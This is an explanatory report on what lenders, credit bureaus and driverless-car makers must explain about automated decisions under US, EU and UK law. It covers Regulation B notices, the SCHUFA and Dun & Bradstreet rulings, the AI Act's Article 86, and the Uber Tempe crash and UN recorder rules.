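Under the new rule, the same notice and figures no longer establish a violation of Regulation B. The woman would need evidence that the lender treated her differently because of her sex. The notice can still help her if the reason it gives is false, or if the lender approved men with the same debts and history. But when the reason is true and the lender applies it to everyone, the notice mostly helps the lender by documenting a neutral reason for the refusal.

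Intentional discrimination includes deliberately using a neutral-looking fact as a proxy for a protected trait. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that the Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies in lending. An applicant cannot tell from a notice citing rental history whether the lender chose that input because of whom it would exclude. To prove that it did, the applicant would need evidence such as internal emails or the development records that Selbst and Barocas want companies to keep.

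The old rule was also hard to use. Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants' race or sex, except in cases such as home loans, so the necessary statistics often did not exist and investigators had to estimate them. Applicants may also have claims under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some state laws also allow them. For credit cards and car loans, though, an applicant's protection now depends much more on where they live.

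### What bank supervisors ask

SR 26-2, the interagency guidance on model risk management issued on 17 April 2026, replaced the letter SR 11-7, in force since 2011. Under the new guidance, the people who check a model should be expert enough to criticise it, independent enough to be objective, and influential enough to get it changed. They should examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and users should understand its limitations.

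This does not require anyone to be able to explain each output. The Federal Reserve treats interpretability measures as optional, so a bank could compare a complex model with other models instead of using an explanation method. Complexity counts as a source of risk but does not rule a model out. If a bank buys a model and the seller keeps the code secret, the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance.

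The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The harms mentioned in the guidance, such as financial losses and errors in financial statements, are mostly to the bank. The guidance would cover a false adverse action notice chiefly as a legal risk.

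A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because the agencies consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to work out suitable controls for them from its existing practices. If a bank has a language model read applicants' bank statements and recommend whom to refuse, Regulation B still applies in full, so the bank must send accurate and specific reasons. But the main federal guidance on checking models does not cover this model, even though the reasons for its recommendations may be much harder to establish than the reasons for a scorecard's results.

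The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, has partly filled the gap for the national banks it supervises. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what the government previously called artificial intelligence. Examiners are to focus more on what would happen if a system failed and how much freedom it has to act than on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

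Explainability is one of many factors that a bank may weigh when it decides how risky a use of AI is, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The OCC acknowledges that a system's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, and says that banks' legal obligations have not changed. The framework sets no enforceable standard, but this may matter less in practice because banks usually follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

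Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. Its director of AI, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. The guarantee would add little to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which already applies whether or not the lender used AI. Audits could add much more, because auditors, unlike applicants, can compare the stated reasons with the model.

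Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr also raised the problem in his speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), saying that AI developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that he wanted to reduce the risk that AI "reinforces biases in consumer lending". If he is right about the developers, a bank that buys a model from one of them may be unable to give the reasons the law requires when it refuses a loan.

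### What the states add

Bank supervisors' guidance does not cover the many lenders that are not banks. One such lender, the student loan company Earnest, reached a $2.5 million settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general in July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at the college an applicant had attended, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The attorney general faulted the company for not testing its models for unfair outcomes, and for the reasons it gave in its refusal notices. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to new testing and oversight of its models.

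An applicant who learned from an accurate notice that Earnest had refused them over their immigration status could have questioned the rule immediately. A notice that cited a college's default rate would have been much less help in a challenge, because showing that the practice disadvantaged Black borrowers takes data on many applicants, as in the Apple Card case. Regulation B no longer recognises claims based on such effects, so states that want to bring one against a student lender now have to rely mainly on their own laws.

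Colorado has gone further with SB 26-189, an act on automated decisions that the governor signed on 14 May 2026. It replaced a broader AI law that the legislature passed in 2024 but that never took effect. The act covers technology that materially influences important decisions about a person, including loan decisions. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they are dealing with such a system. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

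A company can describe a system's role without giving the reason for a decision. For example, "A model scored your application, and we refuse applicants who score below 60" describes an invented model's role quite well, but would not satisfy Regulation B. Much therefore depends on exactly what companies must disclose, and the act gives the state's attorney general until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify this.

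Colorado adds more through the rights it gives people after they receive the description. They can request the personal data that the system used, have factual errors corrected and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Federal law lets a refused applicant dispute an error with the company that compiled a credit report, but does not generally require the lender to reconsider the application. It is unclear, though, whether a low credit limit like those in the Apple Card dispute would count as an adverse outcome.

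Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, since the act gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, if a violation seems fixable, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before starting a case. The act also exempts certain entities to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations, so some lenders may have to do little beyond what federal law already requires.

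California grants similar rights through privacy law. Its privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people in advance, in many cases let them opt out, and explain on request how the system worked and what result it produced for them. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A bank whose staff actually weigh each score against other evidence would probably fall outside them, but Colorado's act could still apply if the score materially influenced the decision. California's privacy statute also exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover, so its rules may affect relatively few ordinary loan refusals.

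## What must be explained under European law?

The European Union (EU) has no equivalent of the US adverse action notice, so a refused borrower there relies mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs almost any use of personal data. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it gave people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that it does in a 2025 case about a phone contract. Two newer laws, on consumer credit and on AI, add rights for some decisions that the GDPR does not cover.

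### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

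Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give people information without being asked. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person directly, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, as credit bureaus mostly do. Article 15 lets people request the information themselves, and the company normally has a month to answer. If a company makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22, all three articles require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and say what consequences it envisages for the person.

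The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but do not bind anyone by themselves. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision. The safeguards it lists include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

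### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision, and argued that the articles require only the general kind. A company has to give the Article 13 notice when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so the notice cannot contain reasons for a decision. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it should mean the same thing. They also noted that the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in a recital, which suggests that lawmakers left it out of the articles on purpose.

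Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that the test should be whether it helps that person use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining the decision. The example of the invented lender supports this, because an applicant who has the formula and knows that they have high debts and a short credit history can work out exactly why they scored 40. Their argument is less convincing for a large neural network, because an applicant could receive a complete description of one and still not know why it refused them.

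Both sides were writing about decisions made without human involvement. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted a right to explanation would achieve much, partly because so many decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. A bank could apparently avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each refusal, or by buying its scores from another company.

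### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU considered the second of these routes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

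If that was right, nobody owed her an explanation. SCHUFA had calculated the score but had not decided anything, and the lender that made the decision did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

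Under the ruling, a credit bureau whose scores banks rely on heavily also needs an exception to Article 22 to produce them, because the CJEU reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority applied the ruling to the credit bureau KSV1870 and found that it had unlawfully used fully automated scoring to deny a consumer energy services, as PPC Land reported.

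It is unclear how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. If a bank's staff review every applicant with a low score and approve a fifth of them, the bureau could argue that its score does not decide the outcome.

The ruling also means that an applicant might have to ask two companies for a full explanation. Suppose a bureau calculates the invented lender's score of 40, and the lender sets the cut-off at 60. The bureau can explain the 40 but may not know the cut-off. In the US, the explanation also has two parts, the key factors in a score and the principal reasons for a refusal, but applicants receive both without asking.

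### The €10 phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good.

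A Viennese court appointed an expert to help decide what information the bureau still had to give her. The expert thought she should receive the personal data the bureau had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. The expert also thought the bureau should list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

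The CJEU, however, held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned. This is much closer to the view of Selbst and Powles than to that of Wachter and her colleagues. The judges used recital 71 to interpret the binding text, and reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language.

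Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A company cannot use complexity as an excuse for failing to explain. The CFPB told US lenders roughly the same thing in the circular it later withdrew. In Europe, the principle comes from a court whose interpretation binds national courts.

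The CJEU also said that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could, for example, accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The invented lender might write: "We used the level of your debts and the length of your credit history. With lower debts you would have scored 75, and with a longer history 65. You needed 60." This is a counterfactual explanation, and it would probably be enough. The wording "Level of debt; length of credit history" is acceptable on a US notice but would probably not be enough in the EU, because it identifies the data and hardly explains the procedure.

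"Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. This mattered in CK's case because what the bureau told her did not fit what had happened to her. The CJEU held that if the bureau had given the phone operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she was entitled to see the operator's version and to learn how the bureau had arrived at it.

The CJEU did not give CK the means to check the explanation herself. The Viennese court had worried that without such means, companies could supply false information. The CJEU replied that people have a right to check that the data about them are correct, but it did not order the bureau to give CK the expert's list of scores. A customer can therefore notice a wrong income or address, but will usually need a regulator or a court to find out whether the model used these facts as described.

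According to PPC Land, a German court in Wiesbaden later ordered SCHUFA to tell a consumer which factors lay behind a score of 85.96%, ruling that a general account of its method was not enough.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to tell CK more, arguing that the information was a trade secret. Austrian law generally supported such refusals, denying people access to their data if that would endanger a company's business secrets.

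The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because authorities have to weigh the interests case by case and a country cannot fix the result in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and can order the company to disclose all or part of the information. It has to respect trade secrets, but the applicant should not be left with no information at all. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

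The authority or court decides in each case how much weight a trade secret deserves. But the conflict should arise less often than companies feared, because applicants are not entitled to the algorithm itself. A bureau can say that lower debts would have produced a score of 75 without disclosing its formula. Even this reveals a lot about a very simple model, since anyone who learned the scores of the invented lender's four kinds of applicant could reconstruct the whole formula. A model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to copy this way.

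The bigger problem is how long enforcement takes. In October 2019, a final Austrian ruling found that CK was entitled to more information. The bureau provided nothing further, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK had to sue again. More than five years after the first ruling, the CJEU sent the case back to Vienna, where a court still had to decide what the bureau should tell her. Few people would go through this for a €10 phone contract, so the judgment will help future applicants mainly if bureaus and regulators follow it without a lawsuit.

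### Statistics that describe no one in particular

On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court limited what people can demand under a different part of Article 15, the general right to a copy of one's personal data. According to PPC Land, a man asked a credit bureau in April 2021 for the data it held on him. He argued that his data included the statistics used to calculate his score, because the bureau had selected them based on his age and place of residence. A lower court agreed in November 2025 and gave the bureau four weeks to hand over the statistics.

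The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision. It held that a score is personal data because it is a judgement about one person. The same figure for a general economic statistic may apply to many people, so the court did not consider it personal data, even if a bureau uses it to calculate someone's score. The lower court had relied on earlier cases about companies that estimated individuals' political leanings. The higher court explained that those estimates were personal data because the companies had attached them to particular people.

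Suppose a credit bureau finds that people in their thirties in one district of Vienna have an average default rate of 4%, and lowers a man's score accordingly. He can find out his score and the age and address the bureau holds for him, but he cannot demand the 4% figure as part of his personal data. It seems he also could not use his right to have personal data corrected if the figure were ten years out of date.

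The court did not decide whether he could obtain the figure as part of the "logic involved", because that question was being dealt with in separate proceedings. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment suggests that the bureau should at least tell him that it compared him with people of his age in his district, since this is one of the principles it applied. It is less clear whether the bureau must also disclose the figure. He might well need it to argue that the comparison was unfair, much as a borrower refused by Earnest would have needed to know about the college default rates.

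### Decisions in which a person takes part

After these rulings, the main gap in the GDPR still comes from the word "solely". If a loan officer seriously considers each application and treats the score as one piece of evidence, Article 22 does not apply, and the specific duty to explain the logic may not apply either. Two newer laws, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024, cover such cases. EU countries were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions.

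| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including scores that others rely on heavily | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems |
| Who must explain | Whoever makes the automated decision, such as a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation that uses the system, such as a lender |
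| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Under the Directive, borrowers can also state their view and ask the lender to review its decision. Because some of the Directive's language comes from the GDPR, Górski thinks courts should refer to the GDPR when deciding what the explanation must contain, though not everyone agrees. He finds the GDPR's wording more technical than the Directive's and apparently narrower.

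The "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 can include a human decision-maker's reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 65, above the cut-off, but a loan officer refuses the loan because the applicant changed jobs last month. Explaining the score would not help the applicant, because the score was high enough. Under Article 86, the lender would have to say that the model's output supported approval and that the officer refused because of the new job. The applicant could then contest the actual reason.

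Article 86 does not specify how much detail a lender must give about the system or the decision. A guide for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) also notes the lack of instructions on what information companies must provide. Courts may well draw on *Dun & Bradstreet*, but they could also interpret "main elements" as a short summary.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the AI Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. If a bank's fraud software blocks an application, Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to an explanation. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can create further exceptions. These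 limits appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up with this year's changes.

The Act applies only to AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that carries out rules written entirely by people. If the invented lender's managers had made up their formula instead of deriving it from data on past loans, Article 86 would probably not cover it. The GDPR would still cover it, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

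Article 86 also applies only "to the extent" that no other EU law provides the same right. Since the GDPR covers fully automated refusals and the Directive covers most consumer loans, Article 86 will probably add little to either. In lending, it may matter most when an employee makes the final decision on a mortgage, which the Directive does not cover. It could matter more to job applicants and students, because the annex also lists recruitment and exam marking.

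Article 86 gives passengers in driverless cars no right to an explanation. The annex lists safety components for managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that category. For AI that is part of the car itself, the Act largely defers to the EU's vehicle approval rules, and Article 86 is not among the few provisions that still apply. The GDPR does not help much either, because it concerns decisions about people based on their data, and braking for a cyclist is hardly such a decision.

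### When applicants can use Article 86

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of them. The new date for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the annex is 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* cites delays in developing technical standards and guidance as a reason for the postponement.

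The postponement applies to three sections of the Act's third chapter, which cover how high-risk systems are classified and the duties of the companies that make and use them. Article 86 is in a later chapter, among the remedies, and the amended text sets no separate date for it. It therefore falls under the general rule and has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Even so, a refused borrower probably cannot use it yet. Another amended provision, Article 111(2) in Osborne Clarke's text, covers high-risk systems introduced before the postponed rules take effect on 2 December 2027. The Act applies to companies that use such a system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every scoring model now in use for the time being, and a lender that makes no significant design changes could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities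 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

A lender could also argue that Article 86 does not yet cover credit scoring, because it applies to "high-risk" systems and the provision that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is postponed. A court might reject both arguments on the grounds that lawmakers delayed the companies' technical duties but left people's right to an explanation in place. The text favours the lender, though, so an applicant who needs an explanation now would do better to rely on the GDPR or the Directive.

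The postponement would cause difficulties even if a court sided with the applicant. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them does not start until December 2027, so many would not know there was anything to ask about. Developers' duty to give lenders usable information about their systems starts on the same date. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a standard document for providing this information, which could also help lenders answer applicants. Without a document like this, a lender that bought its model may be unable to give a good explanation.

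Enforcement is also weak. The AI Act sets maximum fines for breaches of many of its duties, but not for breaches of Article 86, so each country has to set its own penalty. People can complain to a national market surveillance authority. When the Future of Privacy Forum published its timeline, several countries had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems, although the deadline was in August 2025.

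### The UK and proposed changes to the GDPR

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since loosened its own version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, limits the general prohibition to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A British bank can now refuse ordinary loan applications automatically without showing that this is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented. It must still give applicants information about the decision, hear their views, and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

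The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a bank cannot avoid these duties by having an employee approve every refusal without reading it. British applicants can still ask about the logic involved. UK courts may take the *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* judgments into account but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU decided both cases after Brexit.

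The European Commission has proposed a smaller change in the same direction. In November 2025, alongside the amendments to the AI Act, it proposed amending the GDPR to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may make fully automated decisions. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The safeguards would remain, so a refused applicant could still contest the decision.

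Other parts of the proposal may matter more for explanations. One would narrow the definition of personal data. The European data protection authorities have objected that this goes too far, and PPC Land's report on the Austrian ruling of June 2026 described the definition as still under negotiation. Another part would let companies refuse an Article 15 request if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender could try to use this against applicants who ask for an explanation because they plan to sue.

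## What must be explained when a driverless car goes wrong?

A US lender normally has 30 days to give a refused applicant its reasons, or to offer to give them. Nobody has to send an equivalent notice to a person injured by a driverless car, and neither the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act gives that person a right to an equivalent explanation. Under vehicle law, mostly public authorities can ask the manufacturer for evidence of safety before a car goes on sale and for records after something goes wrong. An injured person usually learns the reasons only if an investigator publishes them or a court makes the company disclose them.

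This arrangement makes some sense because a crash, unlike a lender's refusal, can't be reversed. But someone still has to find out why a driverless car crashed, to prevent the next crash and decide who pays. The most detailed public account of such a crash concerns the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed her. Behind the wheel was Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

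The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, published its findings in November 2019. Its investigators used Uber's logs to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg and the path it had predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected movement | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Continues at about 44 mph |
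| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
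| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and starts to slow |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and a vehicle or bicycle as something that might continue along its own lane. It also did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

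Even after it recognised the danger, the software waited a second before acting. Uber had added this delay to avoid needless hard braking after false alarms, a problem that later led Cruise and Zoox to recall cars. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. By the end of that second, even hard braking could not have prevented the crash, and Uber had programmed only a warning and a gradual slowdown for this situation. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the Uber system was driving.

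The investigators could explain all this because Uber's software produced separate classifications and predictions, and because Uber had kept them, though no federal rule required it to. The logs showed that the car had waited for one second, but the investigators needed information from Uber to learn why it had designed the car to wait.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

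The criminal outcome was much simpler. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described this pattern in a 2019 paper on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had only limited control over what it did. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

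Vasquez fits this description only in part. She could have braked at any time, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely needs help, which people do badly. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The case against Vasquez was reasonable when considered alone. The idea of a moral crumple zone better describes the treatment of everyone else, since the investigators named several causes but the criminal courts punished only her.

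The log also records that Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the automated system off. A recorder that stored only who was in control at the moment of collision would have listed her as the driver.

Motoring organisations have raised the same concern about ordinary car owners. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the federation's advocacy director argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. That principle is hard to apply without a reliable record of whether the user or the system was driving in the seconds before a crash.

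### Evidence before approval

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems, which do all the driving when they are switched on. It adopted two parallel texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries such as Japan and EU members, where authorities approve a type of car before it can be sold. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China.

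Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. An official told the AFP news agency that the UN expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The other text does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Under the treaty, a country that decides it cannot do this must tell the forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

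Under the UN rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a car's life. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the automated driving system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

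Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will stop for a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road. It might argue that the sensors detect the person from far enough away and that the software keeps tracking them even if it reclassifies them. The evidence would come from simulations, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer would have to show that its simulations are realistic. If Uber had needed to defend such a claim to a sceptical assessor, someone might well have noticed that its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

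The general standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained that an early 2026 draft gave no way to measure this. It also called the draft's ban on causing collisions unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. The drafters had chosen to rely more on the safety case, the management system and later monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

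That choice makes approval depend heavily on how well the manufacturer argues and how hard the authority questions the argument. A safety case is also closer to a justification than to an explanation, because it gives reasons for letting the system drive. An assessor could accept those reasons without knowing why the car braked on a particular occasion.

Draft guidance on the rules comes closer to covering explanations of single events. In May 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed that if a car has a collision during testing, the manufacturer should have to analyse and explain the root cause before approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show how it fixed the problem. The guidance creates no obligations of its own, and the forum is not due to adopt it until March 2027.

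### What the recorder keeps

With no human driver, the automated system "could be the only witness" of a collision, according to SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021). The UN rules therefore require a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by a co-chair of the group that developed the requirements, says the recorder is meant to help "establish the cause of any crash" and show the status of the automated system and the driver.

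Many cars already carry simpler event data recorders. According to Chen and Hynd's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), a summary of advice to the UK government, these typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

The new recorder logs the time whenever the system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer state such as a stop. If there is a collision or another trigger, it also saves a continuous stretch of data on the car's motion and sensors, as GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes. The drafters moved this guidance into an annex of the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that they agreed in April 2026 to require camera images from seven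 seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

Seven seconds would have covered everything in the Tempe table. Images alone would have shown a woman crossing the road and a car that failed to brake, but not that the software classified her as a vehicle, then as something unknown, then as a bicycle. In February 2026 the drafters also approved definitions for "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, so the recorder should preserve at least part of what the software detected around the car. An investigator would still need the company's help to learn about a rule like Uber's one-second delay.

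The framework's main duties require manufacturers to prove that the system is safe, record what it does and investigate failures. None requires them to show that a person can explain the system's individual decisions. These duties may be enough to produce an explanation for software built like Uber's, but may not be for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from processing the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Such a model may never produce a separate classification such as "bicycle", so there may be nothing between the images and the steering for a recorder to store. Some newer models generate explanations in words, but these may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

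In October 2026, Japan warned in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs that end-to-end systems give limited insight into how they reach decisions, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. It proposed that the drafters list the problems, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. The group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, and its mandate is to keep the rules "technology neutral". Manufacturers may therefore sell end-to-end cars for years before anyone decides how far the cars' decisions must be explainable.

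*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) points out that the framework assumes a car's software will not learn on the road in a way that changes how it drives. This should help investigators in the meantime. If the company keeps each version, an investigator can run the same software on the recorded data and change one thing at a time. For instance, removing the bicycle from the scene might show whether it had caused the model's error. This would give a counterfactual explanation even for a black-box model, provided that the software behaves consistently when rerun.

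The recorder is not mainly for the people in or around the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, users should be able to check on the car's display when the automated system was on or off, subject to data protection limits on the exact times. That could help the owner show that the system was driving. An injured pedestrian cannot check the display and would have to rely on the authorities or a lawyer to obtain the rest of the data.

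### What Cruise left out

Records are useful only if the company hands them over. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had the data to explain why its car pulled over after the crash instead of staying where it was. Engineers hired by its lawyers later found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact.

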